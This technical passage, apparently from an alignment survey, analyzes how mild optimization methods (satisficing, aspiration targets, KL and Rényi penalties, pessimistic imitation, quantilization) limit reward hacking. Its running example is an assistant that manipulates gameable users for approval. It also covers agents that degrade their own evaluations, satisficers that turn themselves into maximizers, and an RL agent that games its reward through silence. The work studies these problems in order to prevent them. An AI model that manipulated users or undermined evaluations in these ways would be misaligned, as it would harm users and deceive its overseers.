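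The gradual response depends on the model's assumption of diminishing returns. If quality grew in proportion to effort, the assistant would maximize $e_1+0.9e_2$ and put all its effort into pleasantness. An arbitrarily small $\lambda$ would make it stop checking facts. Such an abrupt change in behaviour need not cause an abrupt change in value. In the example, the designers would lose nothing, because they value the two tasks equally and add them up. If checking were worth 5% more to them than pleasantness, they would lose about 5% of the possible value. If it were worth over 11% more, the assistant would switch to checking and neglect pleasantness instead.

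A simple inequality explains why. An agent that weighs both objectives accepts a loss of true value only if the evaluation makes up for it:

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{loss of true value}\;\le\;\lambda\times\text{gain in measured score}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is at most one ninth of the gain. In this case, the size of the incentive limits the harm even without an assumption of diminishing returns.

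Under the inequality, an assistant with a weight of 0.1 on thumbs-up will flatter a gameable user for a gain of 0.40 only if it expects the flattery to do less than about 0.044 of harm, measured on the same scale. It might praise a plan to paint a kitchen orange, but it would warn someone who wanted to stop taking heart medication. At a weight of 0.5 it would accept up to 0.40 of harm, at 0.99 up to about 40, and at 1, where it cares only about its score, any amount.

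This protection therefore depends on $\lambda$ staying low and on the assistant foreseeing the harm. A more capable assistant knows more, so it is better at recognising a dangerous plan. But greater capability doesn't lower $\lambda$, and further training on thumbs-up may well raise it. Wang and Huang propose estimating $\lambda$ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. The estimate will be too low if the agent can't tell when the evaluation is off or acts as though someone is always checking.

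### Unmeasured work and a conjectured threshold

More capable agents also take on work that is harder to measure. Wang and Huang argue that each new tool an agent can use could interact with all the others, so the number of things that could go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of quality it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that distortion grows without bound.

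Falling coverage alone doesn't lead to that conclusion. In a version of the square-root example with many equally valuable tasks and $\lambda=0.1$, the result depends on how the evaluation's total weight changes.

| Share of tasks measured | Loss if each measured task keeps the same weight | Loss if the total weight is fixed and falls on the measured tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 4% |
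| 1% | 0.006% | 29% |

In the middle column, the agent does slightly too much of the few measured tasks, which matters less as the share of tasks that are measured shrinks. In the last column, the same total reward depends on fewer and fewer tasks, and the agent neglects almost everything else. The last column's assumption seems closer to how companies train assistants, since one overall score has to guide all of the assistant's work, but testing would have to show which assumption fits a given system.

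In both columns, the agent treats the evaluation as fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent puts all of its effort into the work itself until it reaches some level of capability, and then starts to spend part of that effort on making the evaluation worse, for example by producing answers that are harder to assess.

The reasoning rests on diminishing returns. An agent with little effort to spend gains more from useful work than from undermining the evaluation. As its budget grows, each additional unit of useful work gains it less, until undermining the evaluation gains it more. Suppose, in the two-task example, that each unit of effort spent on making answers harder to assess adds 0.01 to what the assistant maximizes. With a budget of 1, another unit of useful work adds far more than that, and the two become equal only at a budget of about 4,500. The diminishing returns that keep the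 response to a small $\lambda$ gradual would therefore also create the threshold.

Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this conjecture. A proof would have to show that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation rises steadily with capability, and whether it does depends on details they leave open. They also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent may leave its designers worse off. If the first conjecture is correct, tests on agents below the threshold would show a small, gradual distortion and no sign of the change above it.

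### Small decisions and timely corrections

Harm may also stay small because people notice mistakes and correct them before they add up. In the essay *Low stakes alignment*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This definition excludes situations where a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

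The formal version has three quantities. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost if the system behaves well ever after, $k$ the number of decisions it makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what its designers want, to be at most proportional to

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

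One can see how to reach this goal by starting with a history in which the system always behaves perfectly and replacing its decisions one at a time with those it actually made. Each replacement adds at most $\rho$ to the shortfall, and the total shortfall is the sum of these amounts. If retraining makes later decisions better, the sum grows more slowly than the number of decisions. For a simple class of learning problems, mathematicians have proved that standard training methods achieve the square-root rate. Neural networks don't belong to that class, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly, based on heuristic arguments and the experiments known at the time.

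Since the total grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. As a rough illustration, treat a day of conversations as one decision, ignore the constant of proportionality, and suppose developers retrain the assistant with a delay of seven days. After 700 days, the formula allows an average shortfall of about 26% of a day's maximum value. With a delay of one day, it allows about 4%. The assistant would have to run for 49 times as long to reach 4% with the seven-day delay, so shortening the delay helps much more than waiting for the average to fall.

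However, the argument assumes that developers retrain the system on a good objective. If they retrain the assistant on thumbs-up ratings, which reward it for manipulating gameable users, frequent retraining would only make it a better manipulator sooner. Christiano introduces low stakes to isolate this problem, so that researchers can look for a good objective without also having to prevent sudden catastrophes.

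A conversation that matters little to the company can also seriously harm a user. Retraining the assistant next week doesn't help someone it has already persuaded to stop taking heart medication. A conversation like that is low-stakes only if another safeguard can prevent the harm, such as a pharmacist who notices the patient hasn't renewed the prescription.

Greater capability affects both $\rho$ and $k$. An assistant that can move money or change software does more damage per decision than one that can only talk. A faster assistant makes more decisions before the next correction, and if its work is harder to understand, people take longer to discover what needs correcting.

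Small decisions may still add up to a large effect. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage if people don't understand what the pieces are for, because no single piece would give people a reason to step in.

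## Satisficing and penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Much of the argument so far has concerned systems that pick the highest-scoring option they can find. *Mild optimization* is any rule for picking an option that scores well on the proxy but isn't the highest-scoring one. Designers hope it will keep most of the benefit of a roughly accurate proxy while giving the system less reason to exploit the proxy's errors. How much the size of an incentive matters depends on the rule, and under one such rule a smaller incentive can lead to more manipulation.

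### Accepting anything above a threshold

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold. In the running example, a gameable user approves of 50% of honest answers and 90% of manipulative ones. With a threshold of 45%, both kinds of answer are acceptable, and the rule doesn't favor either. With a threshold of 60%, only the manipulative answer is acceptable, so a satisficer manipulates this user every time, just as a maximizer would.

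When several options are acceptable, the system's behaviour depends on how it chooses among them. If it picks the one with the highest score, it is still a maximizer. Suppose instead that the assistant generates candidate answers one by one and returns the first acceptable one, and that one candidate in 1,000 is manipulative. With a threshold of 0.45, honest answers are acceptable, so it manipulates in only 0.1% of cases. If the threshold is 0.60, honest answers fall short, and it rejects them until it generates a manipulative one.

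The size of the incentive matters only because a threshold is more likely to fall within a wide gap between scores than a narrow one. A threshold picked at random between 0 and 1 has a 40% chance of falling between 0.50 and 0.90, but only a 4% chance of falling between 0.50 and 0.54. Developers don't pick thresholds at random, though. If they measure an overall score of 0.696 for the honest assistant and ask for 0.70 as a modest improvement, they rule out the honest policy but allow one that manipulates only gameable users, which scores 0.704. An incentive of 0.008 is then enough to lead to manipulation, unless the assistant can also reach 0.70 by honest means, such as clearer explanations.

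### Whether satisficers turn into maximizers

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a well-known objection to satisficing in a post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer is content once its *expected* utility reaches a certain level. If it wants nine paperclips, it stops when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. (Bostrom's paperclip counter isn't a satisficer in this sense, because it maximizes a utility with an upper limit.)

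Armstrong argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach its threshold. A maximizer with the same utility function always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so on average it does at least as well as the satisficer would. If reaching the threshold requires a complicated plan, the satisficer can turn itself into a maximizer and leave the maximizer to devise and carry out the plan.

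Several commenters replied that a satisficer whose expected utility is already high enough has no need to change. Another commenter then described a case in which a satisficer does need to change. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, plays a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected winnings are 8.5, below her threshold. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected winnings to nine. She can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself before the toss.

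Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she makes one decision at a time. If she could commit to a plan for the whole show, she would plan to turn down the nine. A maximizer would do the same in this game, but if several plans reached Sally's threshold, she could still choose any of them.

Armstrong's argument therefore establishes less than its title suggests. Becoming a maximizer is one of several acceptable options if the satisficer can reach its threshold without doing so, and may be the only acceptable option if it can't. An assistant with an overall threshold of 0.65 already meets this by being honest, so it has no reason to rewrite itself, although the rule permits it. The same applies to a variant from the comments in which the satisficer leaves itself unchanged but builds a separate maximizer, which may keep optimizing long after the satisficer's threshold is met.

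### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer with a low threshold is still allowed to score far above it. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), a sequence of posts from the SatisfIA project, explores agents that are not allowed to do this. In the simplest version, which *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a target, called its aspiration.

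Their example is a household robot sent to buy apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, take public transport, which gets it there before closing time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The robot first calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples it can get after each action. The range is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home.

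Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. The robot gives each action its own aspiration, the value in the action's range closest to 2.5. This is 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. It then picks one action whose aspiration is at most 2.5 and one whose aspiration is at least 2.5, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If it picks staying at home and public transport, it always takes public transport, because that option already averages 2.5.

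After each step, the robot adjusts its aspiration to the new situation. The 2.5 apples were a quarter of the way up the range for public transport, so if the robot reaches the market in time, it aims for a quarter of the way up the range of 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It does this by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. Since it arrives in time with probability 2/3, the overall average is 2.5.

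Heitzig and colleagues prove that this procedure will on average meet any aspiration within the initial range, provided the agent's model of the world is correct. But so will a much cruder procedure, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin once and then either maximizes or minimizes the quantity throughout. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might then randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Because the guarantee covers only the average, safety depends on which actions the agent randomizes between.

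In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once. The task might be to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, or to keep the probability of some undesirable event below a limit. They suggest using the remaining freedom in how to fulfill the task to choose safer actions, such as those that stay close to a default policy or avoid situations in which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing these safety criteria, since that could also have unintended consequences.

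An assistant talking to a gameable user can meet an aspiration of 0.50 by being honest every time. Suppose the aspiration rises to 0.52 and the assistant can give only the honest or the manipulative answer. Manipulation raises approval by 0.40, so the assistant has to manipulate with probability 0.02/0.40, or 5%. If manipulation raised approval only from 0.50 to 0.54, that probability would be 0.02/0.04, or 50%. The smaller incentive leads to more manipulation because each manipulative answer contributes less towards the target.

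Even an aspiration of 0.50 doesn't rule out manipulation. An assistant would also average 0.50 if it gave manipulative answers half the time and useless answers, with an approval rate of 10%, the other half. The designers would need a safety criterion that excludes this mixture, which would require them to recognise manipulation, or at least behaviour unlike the default.

### Penalizing departures from a base policy

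The other family of mild optimizers starts from a trusted base policy. The system may depart from it to get a higher score, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the departure. Companies train language models this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with an earlier version of the model as the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model close to behaviour for which the learned reward is reasonably accurate.

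The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$, it is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where the sum runs over all actions $a$. It is zero if the two policies are the same and large if the system often does things that are rare under the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If one answer in 1,000 is manipulative under the base policy, a policy that always manipulates has a divergence of at least $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats.

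Let $S(a)$ be the score of an action and $k$ the weight of the penalty. The system maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,S(a)\;-\;k\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To find the best policy, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the optimum, no such move can improve the total. Working out the effect of the move shows that the quantity

$$S(a)-k\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

must then be the same for every action. Calling this common value $c$ and solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

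$$\pi(a)=\pi_0(a)\,e^{(S(a)-c)/k}.$$

The system therefore multiplies the base probability of each action by $e^{S(a)/k}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This means that if one output scores $\Delta$ more than another, the system multiplies the ratio of its base probability to the other's by $e^{\Delta/k}$, as *GARDO* (2025) notes in applying such penalties to image generators.

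The table shows how often the assistant manipulates a user if one answer in 1,000 is manipulative under the base policy, all honest answers score the same, and manipulative answers score $\Delta$ more.

| Penalty weight $k$ | Gap of 0.40 | Gap of 0.04 | Gap of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 5% | 0.15% |
| 0.005 | nearly 100% | 75% | 0.22% |
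| 0.0005 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 75% |

The effect of an incentive depends only on the ratio of its size $\Delta$ to the penalty weight $k$. Making the incentive ten times smaller has the same effect as making the penalty ten times heavier. A lower $k$ means stronger optimization pressure, so reducing $k$ by the same factor offsets a smaller incentive.

This table supports both sides of the dispute. For any given $k$, a gap much smaller than $k$ hardly changes the system's behaviour, so small incentives are harmless. But however small the gap is, a low enough $k$ makes manipulation the usual behaviour, and developers who want training to improve the model more have a reason to lower $k$. They may also effectively lower it without noticing. If they multiply all scores by 10 and leave $k$ at 0.05, every gap becomes ten times as large relative to the penalty.

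The assistant manipulates half the time when $k$ equals the gap divided by 6.9, or about 0.058 for a gap of 0.40. If the base policy manipulated a thousand times less often, in one answer in a million, the divisor would be 13.8 and this value of $k$ would be about 0.029. A far more honest base policy therefore lets developers lower the penalty only by half.

The average incentive of 0.008 is misleading here too. With $k=0.05$, applying the formula to it gives a manipulation rate of about 0.12% of conversations, but an assistant that recognises gameable users would manipulate 75% of them, or 1.5% of all users.

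### The penalty on honest improvements

A heavier penalty also holds back improvements, because it depends on how unusual a behaviour is, whether or not the behaviour is good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the approach can reach nearly optimal performance only if the base policy or the proxy is already good enough, and that a lower penalty may let the system exploit the proxy.

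Sometimes no penalty weight $k$ allows a useful change while ruling out a harmful one. Suppose developers want a clearer style of explanation that adds 0.05 to the score and has a divergence of 2 nats. It beats the base policy only if $k$ is below 0.025. Constant manipulation adds 0.40 at 6.9 nats and scores worse than the clearer style only if $k$ is above 0.071, so no value of $k$ meets both conditions. A smaller incentive for manipulation can make the penalty work. If manipulation added only 0.10, any $k$ between about 0.010 and 0.025 would rank the clearer style above both manipulation and the base policy.

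*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test of this kind in four small grid-world games. The researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that exploited the observed reward, and a policy that did well by the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the third policy above the other two. They tried two penalties and two ways of turning learned values into actions in each game, for 16 combinations, and repeated each ten times. In nine combinations, no weight worked in any repetition, and in only two did every repetition have a weight that worked. These are toy environments, and the test compares finished policies without training any on the penalized score, but it shows that tuning the weight can't always make a penalty work.

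The penalties in this test compared the policies' *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. This can detect differences that comparing actions alone would miss. In the simulated insulin task, for example, penalizing unusual doses may not keep a patient's glucose level in its normal range, whereas an occupancy penalty covers the glucose level directly. Across five tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties consistently prevented reward hacking better than action penalties.

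### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL penalty can fail even with a trustworthy base policy if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa and colleagues study *heavy-tailed* scores, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the base policy, the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. A system could copy the base policy except that, for some large $t$, it raises this probability to $1/t$.

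| $t$ | Probability of a score above $t$, before and after | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 → 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion → 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ → 1 in a million | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

As $t$ grows, the rise in the average score stays about the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With $t$ at a million, the system could also raise the probability of a score above $t$ to 1 in 10,000, which would add 150 to its average score and only 0.003 nats of divergence. The divergence doesn't shrink this way for light tails. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising it to $1/t$ would add about 1 nat however large $t$ was.

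Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy can reach any target score, however high, within any permitted KL divergence, however small. If the extreme scores come from errors in the proxy and the true values are light-tailed, such a policy can reach the target while being no better than the base policy by the true objective. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The exponential formula doesn't prevent this, because the multiplied probabilities add up to infinity and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

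Satisficing can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that picks at random among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value falls back to that of the base policy as the threshold rises, because errors account for nearly all very high scores. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, a higher threshold or a weaker penalty raises the average true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

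An assistant scored directly on thumbs-up is safe from catastrophic Goodhart, since no conversation can earn more than one. But developers usually train on the output of a reward model, which may have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that one of the models would score extremely highly. The best text they found was so unlikely under the base model that using it in 1% of replies would have increased divergence from that model by about 13 nats, for a reward gain of roughly 0.02. They did not search all possible texts, and they warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed. Developers could cap the reward, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

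Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalizing a *Rényi divergence* instead. This family of measures gives more weight to large increases in probability than KL divergence does. One member is based on the chi-squared divergence, which is shown in the last column of the table and grows as the KL divergence shrinks. Laidlaw and colleagues had already found that a chi-squared penalty often worked better than a KL penalty in their tasks.

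The chi-squared penalty also changes how the size of an incentive affects behaviour. The system multiplies a base probability by a linear function of the score, so with a penalty of weight $k$ and a score gap of $\Delta$, the multiplier for a rare manipulative answer is about $1+\Delta/(2k)$. With $k=0.05$ and a base probability of 0.1%, a gap of 0.40 raises the probability of manipulation to 0.5%, and a gap of 0.04 raises it to 0.14%. The weights of the two penalties aren't directly comparable, but their responses to a larger gap differ in shape. Under the chi-squared penalty, a gap ten times as large produces ten times the increase in probability, while under the KL penalty it can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one.

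Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy score can rise, if the tails of the score's distribution fall off faster than any power of the score. The theorem doesn't establish that the true value improves. They also trained a small language model on a reward model's scores and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to powers of up to 10. Under the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed, whereas under Rényi penalties they typically rose and levelled off. This supports the theory under artificial conditions, but the judge was another reward model, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails.

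### When the base policy is an imitation

People usually trust a base policy because they trust the humans it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to the base policy doesn't guarantee staying close to those humans. Suppose human advisers never tell anyone to stop taking heart medication, but the base policy assigns that advice a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has seen too little data to rule it out. A system that gives the advice once in 1,000 conversations has zero divergence from the base policy but infinite divergence from the advisers.

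Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, with more weight for shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs and then predicts behaviour that nearly maximizes the reward. If describing the event and the switch takes $n$ extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first. The data fit both equally well because the event hasn't happened yet. A system that waits for the event and then pursues the reward therefore incurs a one-time penalty of at most about $0.69\,n$ nats for the switch, however safely the people behaved.

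More data helps very little. As the imitator's data grows, the simplest events missing from it become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This matters for small incentives because the gain can recur after a one-time penalty. Suppose the switch to manipulating gameable users takes 100 bits, or about 69 nats. With $k=0.1$, the penalty is worth about 7 thumbs-up. At an average gain of 0.008 per conversation, manipulation offsets the penalty after roughly 870 conversations and produces a net gain from then on. This calculation assumes that the penalty applies to the assistant's whole lifetime and that the imitator, given the assistant's earlier manipulation, predicts that it will continue. If every conversation starts afresh, the penalty for switching applies each time, as in the earlier table.

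No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited its KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole chat. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but the base model then predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

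GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent in about 89% of comparisons. Making the chat longer with the same total budget didn't make the silences rarer, and with 20 nats it made them more common. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. The experiment had only seven training runs, and they discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't confirm every step of the theory, since the high reward for silence is not what makes silence simple.

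As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true description of the people being imitated is among those hypotheses, an action they would never take gets a probability of zero, and the system cannot take it under any finite penalty budget. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Under suitable assumptions, these requests become rare over time. But the method is too demanding to compute exactly, and they had no practical approximation to test.

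Designers can also train the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. The paper found that a KL penalty greatly improved the system trained with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. For the assistant, pessimism would help only if it lowered the score of manipulative answers. If gameable users really do press thumbs-up after 90% of those answers, a score of 0.90 accurately predicts the feedback, and pessimism about prediction errors gives no reason to lower it.

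## Quantilization

*Quantilization* limits how often a system may do anything its base policy would rarely do, however high the score. This limits manipulation even when it would earn more thumbs-up. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer if the base policy reflects how people act.

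### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base policy, a proxy score and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. Rank the base policy's actions by expected proxy score.
2. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions have a combined base probability of $q$.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last action would take the total above $q$, only the part of its probability needed to reach $q$ counts. The table shows this for an assistant with $q=0.05$ talking to a gameable user.

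| Answer | Approval rate | Base probability | Part in the top 5% | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Excellent honest | 0.65 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 38% |
| Good honest | 0.58 | 8% | 3% | 60% |
| Ordinary honest | 0.49 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The average approval rate rises from 0.50 to 0.61, mostly because the assistant stops giving ordinary answers. With $q=1$, it would follow the base policy. As $q$ approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximizer limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

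### The guarantee and its proof

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the base probability of an action and $\pi_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The selected actions have a combined base probability of $q$, so dividing by $q$ makes their probabilities add up to 1. An action that falls entirely within the top fraction gets $\pi_0(a)/q$, one on the border gets less, and the rest get nothing. For every action,

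$$\pi_q(a)\;\le\;\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Then

$$\sum_a\pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of its base policy, or 10 times for $q=0.1$ and 100 times for $q=0.01$. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are costly. Demski and Garrabrant find this appealing because it lets designers define a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it, although they think the approach leaves much to be desired.

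Quantilization is also the best rule for designers who don't know which actions are costly and want a limit that holds for any cost function. The limit is that the expected cost never exceeds $1/q$ times the base policy's. A rule that chose some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base policy would break this limit if all of the cost came from that action. Each action's probability is therefore capped at $1/q$ times its probability under the base policy. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these caps by giving the highest-scoring action its full cap, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. Designers who know which actions are costly can do better by excluding them.

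The cap is also relevant to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if the base policy makes doing so bizarre. If people would start a maximizer in one case in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.05$ does so in at most one case in 50,000.

### Quantilizing with a language model

A language model can't rank every possible answer, but it can quantilize by sampling. It might generate 1,000 answers with the base policy, score them, keep the best 50 and return one of those at random. The cap still holds exactly. An answer with base probability $p$ appears $1{,}000p$ times on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in 50 chance of being returned, so the probability of returning that answer is at most $20p$.

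Generating 20 answers and keeping only the best, called best-of-20 sampling, has the same cap as quantilization with $q=0.05$. When one answer in 1,000 is manipulative and scores highest, best-of-20 sampling returns a manipulative answer 1.98% of the time, compared with 2% for the quantilizer. If developers use more computing power to generate 1,000 answers and return the best, this cap no longer holds, whereas a quantilizer can use 1,000 answers to estimate the top 5% more accurately and keep the same cap.

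### Rank instead of size

If manipulation has probability 0.001 under the base policy and $q=0.05$, the assistant manipulates a gameable user at most 2% of the time. This limit is the same whether manipulation raises the proxy score by 0.04, by 0.40, or by a million if the proxy allows such scores. Multiplying every score by ten also has no effect on the assistant's behavior, because the ranking stays the same.

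A limit on KL divergence is much looser than quantilization. The quantilizer's divergence from its base policy is at most $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, but a system constrained only by that limit could manipulate in about 53% of these conversations.

The size of the gain still matters if it affects whether manipulative answers make it into the top 5%. Suppose the approval rates of honest answers follow a normal distribution, and those of manipulative answers have the same spread but a higher average. The table shows how often the assistant then manipulates.

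| Standard deviation of approval rates | Gain of 0.40 | Gain of 0.04 | Gain of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.40% | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2% | 0.21% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the first row, a gain of 0.004 is so much smaller than the differences among honest answers that most manipulative answers stay outside the top 5%, and quantilizing hardly raises the rate of manipulation above the base policy's 0.1%. If the honest answers are all nearly equal, the same gain moves the manipulative answers to the top. After that, neither a larger gain nor a more accurate scorer has any further effect. Much of the earlier argument for ignoring the size of an incentive relied on more capable systems exploiting a small gain more fully, but here the cap limits how far they can do so.

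However, the cap rises as $q$ shrinks. At $q=0.01$ the assistant may manipulate a gameable user up to 10% of the time, and at $q=0.002$ up to half the time. At $q=0.001$ the cap reaches 100%, so if manipulation scores highest, the assistant manipulates every time, as a maximizer would.

Suppose the assistant has ten million conversations a day, 200,000 of them with gameable users, and the base policy manipulates users in 0.1% of conversations, whether or not they are gameable. That makes 10,000 manipulative conversations, 200 of them with gameable users. A quantilizer with $q=0.05$ raises those 200 to 4,000. The other 9,800 disappear, because ordinary users dislike manipulation and manipulative answers to them rank too low to be selected. The total therefore falls from 10,000 to 4,000, but all the remaining manipulation is of gameable users.

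### When the base policy is the problem

The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so it is weak if the base policy itself behaves badly. If human advisers flatter gameable users in 1% of their answers, an assistant that imitates them and uses $q=0.05$ may do so in up to 20% of its answers. If the advisers do it in 5% or more of their answers, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the assistant does it.

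*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with an exact calculation for a system that has only five possible outputs. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare under the base policy. Gradually shifting probability towards the outputs this proxy scores highly raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 under the strongest pressure reported. The other proxy most overrates an output that is already common. With this proxy, both the gradual shift and best-of-$n$ sampling reduce the true reward below the base policy's. An example with five invented outputs can't establish how common the second case is, but it shows that staying close to the base policy doesn't solve the problem when the overrated behaviour is already common under that policy.

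Designers can lower the cap by improving the base policy, for instance by imitating only careful advisers or removing manipulative examples from the data. If the base policy manipulates a thousand times less often, the cap is a thousand times lower, a proportional reduction that a KL penalty doesn't give. The cap still depends on how often the imitation manipulates, not on how often the advisers themselves do.

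Quantilizers also have a less obvious weakness, which MIRI mentions too, when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose half of the advisers' suggestions about changing jobs bring a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100, so that the two cancel on average. If the harmful suggestions score slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ gives only those. The theorem still holds, because the expected harm, counted separately from the benefits, has only doubled from 50 to 100, but there are no longer any hidden benefits to offset it.

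Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares the worst-case guarantees of quantilization, plain imitation and plain optimization. He divides true performance into the explicit reward that the system receives (the proxy) and an implicit reward that covers everything else, and assumes that the demonstrators' average implicit reward is not too far below zero. If implicit reward has an upper limit, the proxy can't underrate an action by more than a known amount, and some quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If implicit reward has only a lower limit, either imitation or optimization does at least as well as any quantilizer. The optimizer's guarantee in this case resembles the one for a proxy that is nearly right about everything. If implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

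### Choosing $q$ without knowing the costs

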